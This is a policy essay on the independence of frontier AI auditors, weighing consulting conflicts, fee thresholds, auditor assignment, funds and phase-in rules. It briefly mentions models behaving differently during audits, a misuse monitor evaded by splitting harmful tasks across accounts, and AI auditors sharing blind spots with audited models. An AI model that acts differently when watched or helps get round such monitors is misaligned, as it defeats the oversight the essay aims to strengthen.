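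A requirement to follow standards also has little effect until those standards exist. California's law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Until there are such standards for frontier models, an auditor could use almost any reasonable method.

The Chamber also objected to SB 813's proposed commission, arguing that seven people couldn't know enough to set standards for AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field, whereas established standards organisations bring together thousands of experts over many years. In response, the committee suggested that the bill's author give the commission more staff or have working groups develop the individual standards.

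The Chamber is right that a small board can't do the technical work by itself. The PCAOB also has a small board, but it employs many inspectors and other specialists. The alternative, a large standards organisation, is slower, and AI models can change several times before it finishes a document.

The shortage of auditors is a good reason to phase in audit requirements and to be careful about excluding people with useful experience, but a much weaker reason to leave the conflict-of-interest rules vague. Illinois could define "financial interest", or require auditors to publish their consulting income from each developer, without disqualifying any experts.

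## How far the accounting evidence applies to AI

The accounting evidence probably understates both the harm from consulting ties in AI audits and the value of expertise. Financial auditors face a risk of lawsuits and inspections that AI auditors mostly don't, so consulting could compromise AI audits more than the studies of listed companies suggest. Those studies also compared firms that could all do a competent financial audit, whereas some firms that sell AI audits may not be competent to do them. This strengthens the case for separating audits from advice and also for keeping the few real experts in the market.

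### No agreed rules to audit against

A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against detailed rules, such as when a sale counts as revenue. Brundage and colleagues note that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria. Proposed methods also vary a lot. Davis and colleagues counted more than 28 approaches, aimed at 33 qualities, just for auditing how the parts of AI systems work together. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes similar variation in scope, metrics and method across AI audit frameworks in general.

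Vague criteria strengthen the case for separating auditing from consulting, because they let an auditor be lenient without writing anything false. If a developer's safeguards block 97% of dangerous requests, no rule determines whether that is enough, and an auditor hoping for a consulting contract can call it adequate. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, Big Four auditors judging this kind of unclear case leaned towards whoever had supposedly hired them. But vague criteria also make expertise more valuable, since the auditor has to decide what to test and what counts as failure.

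A standard doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examined a standard for auditing software that analyses DNA evidence, along with five published audit reports. The standard used vague language, left key concepts undefined and let auditors assess connected parts of an audit separately. An audit could therefore comply with the standard and still fall short of the standard's aims.

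### Scarcer skill and faster change

When independence rules disqualify one accounting firm, most companies can hire another with similar skills. Frontier AI has only a few hundred full-time specialists, so disqualifying one firm could leave a developer with a much worse auditor. This is a good argument against rules that exclude experts altogether, but a weaker one against banning auditors from advising the developers they audit, because a disqualified expert can still audit another developer.

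Scarcity also gives good auditors some bargaining power. A developer that dismisses one over a harsh report may struggle to find another, so the auditor has less to fear from reporting a problem. But this helps only if the developer needs a good auditor. The White House accord doesn't define a qualified auditor, so a signatory could switch to a weaker firm and still comply.

A company's accounts for last year stay the same after the audit, but an AI system keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, doing extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and monitoring the system's behaviour continuously with automated tools. An auditor that monitors a system every day gets closer to the developer's staff, and could end up operating a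 safety control that it also has to assess. Clear limits on the auditor's role are therefore more important when the system changes faster.

### Failures that nobody traces to the auditor

A flaw in an AI model can stay hidden for years. If someone exploits it, investigators may not be able to tell which safeguard failed or whether the auditor should have noticed.

In the earlier example, an auditor that also sold the client consulting kept quiet if the chance of exposure was below 15%, a threshold that fell to 2.5% without the consulting. Separating auditing from consulting therefore makes honesty more likely, but where exposure is very unlikely, it isn't enough without inspections or some other way to catch bad audits.

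The people harmed may also have no dealings with the developer or its auditor. Investors can sell their shares if they distrust an audit, but the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have heard of the auditor. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that after the accord was signed, Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that the American public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions and called for "robust legal liability".

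An auditor can also miss a problem because the model behaves differently during the audit. In Transluce's tests of how models treat different users, older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Krywko reports that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this. Hidden changes in behaviour make problems harder to find, and make it harder to prove later that an auditor who missed one was dishonest rather than unlucky.

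Governments could make AI auditors more liable, but Brundage and colleagues point out that most auditors have far less money than the developers they assess. Auditors facing huge damages might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. A developer could also sue over a harsh report that hurt its sales, which would give auditors a reason to withhold criticism. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow best practice, so long as either the auditor or the developer remains liable for any harm.

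Weak liability also supports one argument against separating auditing from consulting, because in Chan and Liu's model, restricting consulting makes audits worse when liability is low. The model ignores reputation, which is a serious omission in accounting but perhaps a smaller one in AI, where no major scandal has yet shown whether clients would leave an auditor that hid a problem.

### Six clients and a 15% threshold

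The accord's six signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. If all six pay the same fee to one auditor that has no other income, each provides 16.7% of the auditor's income.

This is just above the threshold in the international ethics code for accountants. Under IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), if a public-interest client has provided more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before the firm issues its opinion. After five years above 15%, the firm has to resign. IRBA's *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024) gives the same limits. British rules are stricter and normally allow no more than 5% from a listed or public-interest client, according to the accountants' body ICAEW.

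The IESBA code doesn't bind firms that audit AI systems, but such a rule would be awkward for them. An auditor that resigned from one of the six developers would then get 20% of its income from each of the other five. The code does allow a firm to stay on if a regulator or professional body agrees that this is in the public interest, and a lack of alternative firms can be a reason.

An auditor can reduce its dependence by finding other clients. If n developers each pay a fee F, and the auditor earns X from everyone else, then:

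share from each developer = F ÷ (n × F + X)

The table assumes a fee of $1 million, about the minimum that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a several-month audit at the level they recommend for the most advanced developers.

| Developers audited | Share from each, with no other income | Other income needed to reach 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $5.67 million |
| 2 | 50% | $4.67 million |
| 3 | 33.3% | $3.67 million |
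| 6 | 16.7% | $0.67 million |
| 7 | 14.3% | None |

If each signatory hired a different specialist, every auditor would need several million dollars from other work to avoid depending on one client's fees. Having more auditors therefore makes fee dependence worse unless each one works for several developers or has other customers.

The source of an auditor's other income affects how much it depends on the developers it audits. If the auditor of all six also sold each of them $1 million of advice, each developer's share of its income would stay at 16.7%, but the auditor would have twice as much to lose from upsetting any of them. If it sold $2 million of advice to just one, that developer would provide 37.5% of its income. Advising companies it doesn't audit would lower each audited developer's share. A ban on all consulting could therefore make specialist auditors more dependent on developers,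 while a ban on advising the companies they audit would not.

The 15% threshold is a rough warning level, and an auditor with seven equal clients isn't much more independent than one with six. A large consulting firm could also stay well below the threshold while its AI audit team depended entirely on the six developers. IESBA partly covers this by also treating one partner's or office's heavy reliance on a client as a threat.

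### Whether consulting knowledge transfers

The best sign that consulting gives auditors useful knowledge in accounting is that companies that bought tax services from their auditor restated their accounts less often. IESBA generally forbids firms from letting other services influence the audit fee, but it allows the fee to reflect cost savings from experience gained in those services. This exception recognises that consulting can make an audit cheaper, though not necessarily better.

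A firm that builds a misuse monitor for a developer learns how such monitors tend to fail. That knowledge is useful in any AI audit, and the firm can gain it by working for developers it doesn't audit. The firm also learns how that developer's monitor works, which it can't learn from work for other developers. But what it learns about that monitor goes out of date when the developer changes its systems, and a new auditor can learn much of it by talking to the developer's staff.

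Because of confidentiality, separating auditing from consulting could limit auditors' expertise more in AI than in tax. Tax law is public, so an adviser can use the same expertise for every client. Much of what a consultant learns at a frontier developer is secret, and the developer may forbid the firm from using it to audit a competitor. Brundage and colleagues mention concerns about information leaking between companies that share an auditor. If developers enforce strict secrecy, audit firms may have trouble building general expertise through consulting.

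### Audit skill without AI expertise

Some audit work requires little knowledge of AI. Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to financial statements, and safety measures to a company's internal controls. An accountant can check whether a figure in a system card matches the test records, or whether a manager approved a release in advance. A careful accountant would also have noticed that some selection rates in New York's published bias audits didn't match the numbers beside them.

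It is harder to find out that a developer should have run a different test. *Outsider Oversight* gives the example of NIST, the American standards agency, which regularly tested facial recognition systems but didn't measure differences between demographic groups. As a result, it missed for years that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. NIST had technical experts and no obvious consulting conflict, but its tests were too narrow. An outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to the problem.

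General audit skill is therefore useful but not enough. An accounting firm could check records and manage evidence while AI specialists decide what to test. It would be safer for the specialists to lead, because the study of Taiwanese auditors found that the lead auditor's own expertise mattered.

### When the auditor uses the same model

Audit firms increasingly use AI agents to test controls. If the agent runs on the same model as the system it is checking, both may make the same mistakes, a problem that fee rules don't cover.

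*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor's AI shares with the auditee's, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by a regulator's appointee would get a 0 if the auditor used the auditee's model and relied on that model's own account of its actions.

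Suppose the auditee's AI and the auditor's AI each miss a fraction p of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. Then:

probability that both miss a fault = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two checks each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% of faults get past both. If their misses are perfectly correlated, both miss the same 10%, and the second check adds nothing. Using another company's model for the second check helps, but perhaps less than expected. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much independent information as two. This implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which 4.9% of faults would get past both checks. Those judges were scoring text, though, and AI auditors may behave differently.

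Ghanem and Al-Bander also compare an outside firm that uses the auditee's model family with an internal team that uses different models and fixed, rule-based checks. They assume that the outside firm reports 90% of the faults it finds and the internal team 60%. Of the faults that the auditee missed and that each is worst at catching, the outside firm's AI finds about 10%, so the firm reports just under 9%. The internal team's AI finds about 86%, so the team reports about 52%.

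These figures follow from assumptions, not measurements, and exclude anything the human auditors find themselves. Under a less favourable assumption about its technology, the internal team's figure drops to about 31%. The comparison shows how a shared blind spot could cancel out the benefit of hiring an outsider, but it doesn't show that internal teams do better audits.

A ban on consulting wouldn't stop an auditor with no other ties to a developer from using that developer's model. Auditors could disclose which models they use, and have people or ordinary software repeat the most important checks. Using a competitor's model is harder, because the developer may not want its secrets sent to a competitor. An auditor could instead run an openly available model on a secure computer at the developer's offices.

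### Which findings carry over

The table sorts the main accounting findings by how well they are likely to apply to AI.

| Finding from accounting | Does it apply to AI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audits suffer when auditors hope to sell more consulting later | Probably | The motive is the same |
| Inspecting auditors improves audits | Probably, if the inspectors understand AI | Auditors have a reason to fear getting caught |
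| Offices that focus on consulting do worse audits | Probably | The same scarce experts are needed for both |
| The lead auditor's own expertise matters | Probably | AI auditors have to decide more for themselves |
| Current consulting fees usually do little harm | May reverse | AI auditors face less risk of exposure and lawsuits |
| Specialist firms do no better than other audit firms | May reverse | Differences in basic competence are probably larger |
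| Auditors are stricter with struggling clients that matter more to the local office | May reverse | Fear of lawsuits probably explains it |
| New auditors do worse in their first few years | May weaken | Knowledge of the client goes out of date faster |
| Buying tax services goes with fewer restatements | Says nothing about AI | AI audits have no close equivalent |
| Quality drops once other services reach about a quarter of an office's fees from audit clients | Says nothing about the right limit for AI | The estimate comes from restatements |

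The finding that current consulting fees usually do little harm is one of the least safe to apply to AI, and firms that want to sell both audits and consulting have the most reason to cite it. The lack of a difference between specialist audit firms and others is an equally poor reason to let generalists audit frontier models.

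## Ways to structure the market, compared

For frontier developers, the evidence favours auditors that do no other business with the developer they audit. Someone other than the developer should choose and pay them, and a public body should re-check their work. Ordinary commercial AI probably needs less. Banning auditors from auditing their own work, publishing fees and running random repeat audits would deal with much of the problem there, even if developers still chose their own auditors. Much of this is judgement, because nobody has compared these arrangements in AI.

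A government has to decide what auditors may sell and, separately, who picks and pays them. The debate over consulting is mostly about the first decision, but an auditor that does no consulting still has a reason to please a developer that can replace it next year.

### What an auditor may sell

The table compares seven structures with a market that has no rules on auditors' other business. The entries are judgements based mainly on evidence from accounting.

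| Structure | Finding problems | Reporting them | Supply of auditors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | No change | Small gain, if readers can act on it | No loss | Very low |
| Ban on auditing one's own work | Loses the builder's knowledge, gains a fresh look | Gain where the auditor was the builder | Small loss | Low |
| Ban on all other business with the auditee | Much the same | Larger gain | Moderate loss | A new auditor's learning time |
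| Audit-only firms | Less distraction, but experts may leave | Large gain, offset by dependence on audit fees | Large loss at first | High |
| Separate audit unit in a larger firm | Less distraction | Small gain | No loss | Reorganising the firm |
| Lead auditor who hires specialists | Large gain, if the lead understands AI | Depends on each member's ties | Gain | Coordination |
| Public auditor | Depends on its budget and pay | Large gain, with some political pressure | Competes for the same experts | Taxes or an industry levy |

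Disclosure is the cheapest rule and excludes no auditors. Desai wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before the work starts, which would let a board or a large customer object in time. Brundage and colleagues cite research suggesting that publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays for it. But disclosure helps only if the people who read it can act on the conflict. If a developer's auditor also earns $20 million from advising it, an insurer can refuse to cover the developer, but the victim of a cyberattack has no similar way to respond.

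A disclosure rule also misses whatever its drafters forgot to ask about. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AEF-1 standard because its employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister co-founded the developer and offers him a job at four times his salary during the evaluation.

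A ban on self-review is only slightly more restrictive, since it disqualifies a firm only from auditing what it built. An engineer who overlooked a way around a filter while building it will probably miss it again when testing the filter. To keep the builder's knowledge available, the developer could require the builder to hand over its design documents, list the faults it knows about and answer the new auditor's questions. The ban's main weakness is that it doesn't cover other income a firm earns from the developer. A firm could earn $50 million from advising a developer on data centres and still audit that developer's safety controls.

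Banning auditors from all other business with the companies they audit closes that gap. The ban should also cover work the auditor hopes to win later. The EU's limit for online platforms, a year before and after the audit, is a reasonable starting point, though no study identifies the right period.

A full ban could leave some developers with no capable auditor to hire, as critics worry, depending on how the consulting is spread. Suppose there are six developers and five capable firms, and each firm advises two developers. The ban then removes ten of the 30 possible pairs of auditor and developer, which leaves the average developer with more than three firms to choose from. But if all five firms advise the same developer, that developer has none. It could then ask for an exemption because no independent auditor exists, even though it caused the shortage itself. A regulator could prevent this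 by requiring each developer to keep at least two capable firms free of other contracts with it.

Audit-only firms go further, because they can't hope to sell consulting to anyone and have no consulting projects to distract them. Accredited certifiers of management systems already work under a version of this rule, so audit-only firms can be viable, at least when audits consist mostly of interviews and document review. Frontier audits need people who are much harder to keep. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the few people with both technical and governance skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing. An audit-only firm also depends more on each developer's audit fee. Governments should encourage such firms, perhaps with grants or long contracts, but allowing only them would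 be a mistake while there are so few.

Separating the audit practice within a larger firm does not reduce the number of available auditors. It is a sensible way to keep them from being distracted by other work, and it would suit the Big Four, whose AI specialists would otherwise spend most of their time on consulting. Because the firm still profits from both businesses, separation would work better alongside a ban on other business with the companies it audits than in place of one.

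### A lead auditor with hired specialists

Hardly any organisation has all the skills for a frontier audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a lead auditor to coordinate the work, hire specialists where necessary and take responsibility for the whole result. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, told Kahn that such "dream teams" might include people from an audit firm, a company that tests computer security by breaking in, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university.

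This structure lets a regulator apply the strictest rules to the person with the most control. The ban on shares that Brundage and colleagues propose, for example, applies only to lead auditors. They leave it to more detailed standards to settle awkward cases, such as a lead auditor whose pension is in an index fund that owns a little of Google. They also suggest that the limit on fees from one client may have to be higher for frontier AI than in other fields.

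The easiest way to evade the conflict rules would be to name an independent lead auditor and let a conflicted subcontractor do most of the work. Brundage and colleagues accept that this could happen, but argue that it could happen under any conflict rules. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A signature is a better safeguard if the signer knows enough to overrule the specialists, as Chin and Chi's study of Taiwanese auditors also implies. An accounting firm that leads an audit it doesn't understand would be close to a front for its subcontractors. If only one member of the team can judge the biology tests, any shares that person holds matter a lot, even if the task is narrow, so a second biologist should repeat some of the work.

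### A public auditor

Governments could also do the audits themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mainly in the United States, including those for aviation, medical software and company accounts. They divided each audit into developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it, and asked who did each part.

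Public bodies tended to do more of the audit work when outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They are heavily involved in every step of auditing aircraft. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure for AI. A government first assesses how critical an audit is on those four measures. If it is highly critical, a public body or a government-appointed auditor should do it. If not, the work should go to whoever already has the staff, skills and access, or can acquire them most cheaply. For advanced AI, this gives public bodies a direct role in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that look inside a model. Private firms would check governance and security and run tests that need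 only a model's answers, under a public body's supervision.

The study's main weakness, which Stein and colleagues acknowledge, is that it describes who audits but not how well they do it. Aircraft may have public auditors because they are better at the job, or because governments took on the work decades ago and kept it. Stein and colleagues assume that mature industries have mostly matched auditors to risks sensibly. That is plausible for aviation, but financial auditing was also mature when Enron collapsed in 2001, after its auditor had approved misleading accounts.

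The practical objection to public auditors is staffing. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people, though they call their figures rough. *Outsider Oversight* points out that the American drug regulator, which approves medical AI, has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data. A public auditor without enough experts can end up relying on the auditee, as a weak private one would. But Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, so a government can hire such people if it is willing to pay. Since every expert it hires is one fewer for private auditors, it makes sense to save public staff for the tests that governments have the best reason to keep secret, such as those on biological weapons.

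### Who chooses the auditor

Developers that choose their own auditors can move quickly and pick people whose skills suit the system. But they can also choose auditors who will be lenient, which is the main reason to give the choice to someone else.

Letting the board hire and dismiss the auditor would be the smallest change. The White House accord already calls for a committee of independent directors, whose duties, Mascellino reports, should include making sure the company fixes the problems its auditors identify. That committee could easily take on this role too. But audit committees work in finance partly because directors answer to investors, who lose money when the accounts are wrong. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who own no shares, and investors may even gain from a lenient audit if it gets a model released a few months before a competitor's. The board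 is still a better choice than the managers whose controls are under review.

A regulator could instead assign auditors from an approved pool. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where auditors reported most violations once they were assigned, properly paid and checked. But random assignment could send a specialist in hiring software to examine a model's hacking abilities. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool that assigns audits according to each audit firm's expertise, which avoids the worst mismatches.

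A regulator could shortlist, say, four firms that have the right skills and no other business with the developer. The developer could strike one off, perhaps because it works closely with a competitor, and the regulator would draw at random from the other three. Because the developer can't steer the job to a firm it likes, a reputation for leniency brings a firm very little work. The regulator would need enough expertise to write a good shortlist, and a government with a grudge against a developer or an evaluator could abuse its control of the list. Publishing the criteria and the shortlist would make abuse easier to spot.

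Assigning auditors from a pool also protects independence less if everyone in the pool has the same ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum share funders, board members and former employers. One METR board member, for example, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Shared backgrounds don't prove shared bias, and some are unavoidable in a small field. But a pool of nonprofits with the same donors offers less protection than its size suggests, which is a good reason to include universities, security firms and accounting firms. In a letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks each developer to use several evaluators with different viewpoints, which would help only if the viewpoints really differ.

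### A common fund

Developers could pay into a common fund that pays for the audits, whoever chooses the auditor. The fullest proposal, in Tech Policy Press, would have each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 that share was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about what a large American company pays for its financial audit. The fund would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society, set minimum qualifications for assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference.

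If six companies each paid $10 million a year, the fund would have $60 million a year, enough for 60 audits at $1 million each, the minimum Brundage and colleagues give for an audit at the level they recommend. The fund would run short of auditors long before it ran short of money, so it should probably spend a large part of its early income on training them.

Some developers rent much of their computing power instead of building data centres. The contribution formula is based on capital spending, which doesn't include rent, so these companies would pay very little for their size. A levy on everything a company spends on computing for AI would be fairer.

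The more serious problem is that any company can stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a harsh report. If the largest contributors dislike the same assessor, the fund's managers may stop using it for fear of losing their money. A law could make the payments compulsory, as American law does for the companies whose fees support the PCAOB. Even before such a law passed, keeping developers off the panel that selects assessors would help.

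A fund also wouldn't stop a developer from withdrawing access after a harsh report. Bak-Coleman names future access as a form of pressure that AEF-1 can't address, and Brundage and colleagues recognise the same risk. Only a legal right of access or a multi-year contract would remove this risk.

### An insurer as the client

Insurers could choose auditors and pay them. The accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed this for company accounts in 2002, after Enron, and called it financial statement insurance. It would work like this:

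1. An insurer examines a company's accounting and offers several amounts of cover, each at a stated premium.
2. Shareholders vote on how much to buy, and the company publishes the amount and the premium.
3. The insurer hires and pays the auditor.
4. If the auditor approves the accounts, the policy takes effect.
5. If the accounts turn out to be wrong and investors lose money as a result, the insurer compensates them up to the limit.

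The auditor would then work for the insurer, which loses money when the auditor misses something. Investors could also judge what the insurer thinks of the accounts from the published premium, because a company with weak accounting would have to pay more or buy less cover. Ronen's plan remains a proposal, so there is no record of how well it works.

For AI, the insurer would cover harm from the developer's models. Suppose the policy pays up to $500 million, and a good audit lowers the chance of a full payout from 3% to 1%. The audit then saves the insurer an average of $10 million (2% of $500 million), so the insurer has a good reason to hire a careful auditor and would gain nothing from a flattering report.

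But suppose the disaster would cause $50 billion of harm. The same audit is then worth $1 billion to the public, 100 times its value to the insurer. A $15 million extra test would be an excellent investment for society but a bad one for the insurer. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate losses better than catastrophes, and it works only where the law lets victims claim. According to the proposal in Tech Policy Press, AI risks are also harder to insure than those of an industry such as carmaking because they are more systemic and global.

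Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals" for auditors. Two of the paper's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has also donated to AVERI, the institute Brundage founded. The argument is still reasonable, but insurers would gain a large market if governments accepted it. A sensible compromise would let insurers commission additional audits while someone else commissions the legally required one.

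### Who checks the auditors, and for what

*Outsider Oversight* favours an oversight board for AI auditors, based on a comparison of audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. It concludes that an audit system depends on how it picks its targets, how independent the auditors are, what access they get, what standards they follow and what happens after the report. An individual auditor can't settle most of these questions. For example, a small evaluator can't force a developer to open its records, but a board with legal powers might be able to.

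Brundage and colleagues want a similar body, a nonprofit that sets government-approved standards and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could, for example, give a second auditor the same access to repeat the audit, which is the closest AI equivalent of the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

A board can become weak or political, as the PCAOB's recent troubles suggest. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this risk by having several governments appoint the members, drawing money from different sources, and reserving a significant share of seats for people outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments may take years to agree, so one country would probably have to start alone. A weaker board is still likely to be better than none, provided it publishes enough for outsiders to see when it is too lenient with auditors.

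Even an honest and skilled auditor does little good if the rules require auditing the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's law on hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Another example would be a certificate that gave a developer a defence in court even though the audit behind it had never examined the harm in question.

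The usual reply is that narrow audits are cheaper and easier to check. An auditor with a broad duty to look for "harm" has a lot of room to be lenient. But the New York audits were narrow and still contained errors, so narrow rules don't guarantee accuracy. A practical answer is to require a short list of tests that an inspector can repeat, and also pay the auditor for some time to look for problems the rule-makers missed.

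### One bid under three sets of rules

Suppose a specialist firm built the monitor that a frontier developer uses to spot misuse. The monitor reads each account's conversations separately, so it misses criminals who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. This weakness is realistic, since Brundage and colleagues mention that academics demonstrated such an attack before anyone discovered it in real use. The firm earns $2 million a year maintaining the monitor, and it now bids $1 million to audit the developer's safeguards.

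| | Disclosure only | No other business with the auditee | Assignment and a common fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Anyone, including the builder | Any capable firm with no other contracts with the developer | Firms from an approved pool with no other contracts |
| Who chooses | The developer's managers | The board's committee | A regulator |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | A fund that all developers pay into |
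| Who re-checks the work | Nobody | An accrediting body reviews the paperwork | Public inspectors repeat some of the tests |
| What is lost | Independence | The builder's knowledge and a few weeks | The same, plus some choice of specialist and some speed |

If disclosure is the only requirement, the company that built the monitor can win the audit. It starts at once, tests the monitor thoroughly on single accounts, and mentions its maintenance contract on page two of its report. It may not think to test several accounts together, because it didn't consider that case when it designed the monitor. If one of its engineers notices the gap, reporting it would mean admitting a design mistake to a client worth $2 million a year.

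Under a ban on other business, the committee hires a lead auditor that has never worked for the developer and brings in a security firm. The two spend three weeks learning how the monitor works, partly by questioning the builder, who has to answer. The security firm attacks the system as a criminal would and has a good chance of finding the gap. But the committee can replace the lead auditor next year, so the auditor might describe the gap as a "recommendation for improvement" instead of saying that the safeguard fails.

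When an auditor is assigned and paid from a fund, they have much less reason to soften the wording, and inspectors might repeat the attack and ask why the auditor played it down. The assigned auditor may be slightly less suited to the job than the one the committee would have picked, and the draw and security checks take time.

Whether the third arrangement works better than the second depends on how much auditors withhold under the second. Suppose, with invented percentages, that the committee's auditor finds 60% of serious problems and reports 90% of those, so 54% come to light. If the assigned auditor finds 55% and reports 95% of those, about 52% come to light, which is slightly worse. But if the committee's auditor reports only 70% of what it finds, only 42% come to light under the second arrangement, and assignment is clearly better. Nobody knows the true reporting rate for AI audits,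 which is a strong reason to start repeating some of them now.

### The combination for frontier developers

The third arrangement, in which a lead auditor understands AI and a public body runs the most dangerous tests, is the best goal for frontier developers. A mistake involving one of these developers could harm a great many people, and there are few enough of them for a regulator to assign each an auditor. Some parts of the arrangement have much stronger support than others.

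| Part of the combination | Main support | How far it rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors re-check audits | Studies of inspected financial auditors, and the Gujarat experiment | Least, though second opinions on AI can reasonably differ |
| The developer neither chooses nor pays | Gujarat, where both changed along with re-checking | Partly, since measuring smoke takes less skill |
| No other business with the developer, including afterwards | Research on auditors who hoped to sell more consulting | Partly, and the length of the ban entirely |
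| The lead auditor understands AI | One observational study in Taiwan, and the nature of the work | Largely |
| No auditing one's own work | Reasoning and long practice, with few direct tests | Largely, though few people dispute it |
| A public body runs the most dangerous tests | Practice in aviation and other high-risk industries | Almost entirely |

The ban on self-review needs no time limit as long as the developer uses what the firm built. The wider ban on other business should expire after a set period, so that a firm can move from advising to auditing and bring its knowledge with it.

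If a government can't adopt all of these measures, inspection and the ban on self-review should come first. Inspection has the strongest evidence behind it, and the self-review ban has almost no drawbacks. Assignment is harder to introduce, and its benefits are less certain where auditors differ widely in skill.

### Ordinary commercial AI

Thousands of companies sell software for sorting job applications or answering customers' questions. Many are small, and most of their mistakes are less dangerous, so a regulator couldn't sensibly assign an auditor to each one. Desai warns that if assurance is too expensive, smaller developers won't take part. Desai has a commercial interest here too, but the concern is fair.

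For these companies, it would probably be enough to ban self-review, accredit auditors, publish the fees for other services and repeat audits at random. Developers could still choose their auditors and buy unrelated services from them. Financial auditors seem to manage that milder conflict of interest reasonably well when they have some reason to fear getting caught, which the repeat audits would provide.

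Repeat audits needn't cost much. Suppose a city requires 1,000 audits a year at $20,000 each, and a second auditor repeats 5% of them. The 50 repeats cost $1 million, which adds $1,000 to the price of each audit. Suppose also that an auditor would lose $10,000 in profit by reporting a problem, and that a repeat always exposes a false report. With a 5% chance of a repeat, the auditor does better financially by reporting honestly if the penalty for a false report is more than $200,000. A busy auditor would lose much more than that if it lost its accreditation.

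The calculation holds only if the second auditor is competent and gets the original data, which New York's reviewers didn't have. The 5% figure is also a judgement. Gujarat's colleges repeated a much larger share of audits, and nobody has tested how low the share can go. A regulator could start with a high share and reduce it as the results improve.

Some commercial systems deserve the stricter rules. If a hospital's diagnostic software could injure thousands of patients, Stein and colleagues' reasoning about critical audits applies to it too. Likely harm is a better basis for choosing which rules apply than the size of the developer or the computing power behind its model.

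### Phasing the rules in

A government that introduced every rule at once could leave some developers with no qualified auditor, or with a generalist who signs whatever the specialists write. But if it waits for the market to mature, firms will meanwhile sign consulting contracts that they will later fight to keep.

Three of the rules can start immediately because they need no extra auditors: the ban on self-review, the ban on fees that depend on the result, and the publication of everything an auditor earns from a developer. The companies hiring auditors under the White House accord could adopt all three before their 31 December deadline.

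The ban on other business could follow about a year later, so that firms have time to choose which developers to audit and which to advise. A developer that can't find an independent auditor could apply for an exemption. The exemption should be public and expire after one audit, and a second auditor should repeat the parts of the work where the conflict of interest is worst.

Assigning auditors to developers and strictly limiting fee dependence should wait until there are enough auditors. A regulator could, for instance, check whether every developer has at least three qualified firms with no other contracts. Brundage and colleagues want independent analysts to publish figures on audit capacity at least quarterly, and the regulator could use those figures for this check. Limits on fee dependence could start at 30% of a firm's income and fall to 15% as the firms find more clients.

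Accreditation can help the supply of auditors grow if it has several levels. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification with specialist endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity or biosecurity, and would let people without the qualification do limited technical work. A doctoral student could start by running tests under supervision and lead audits a few years later.

Firms that both audit and advise would benefit from a long shortage of auditors because it would extend the exemptions, and developers might not mind one either. If the exemptions end only when there are enough auditors, they could therefore last for years. The law should also set a final date, perhaps four years away, after which the full rules apply unless the regulator publishes evidence that there are still too few auditors.
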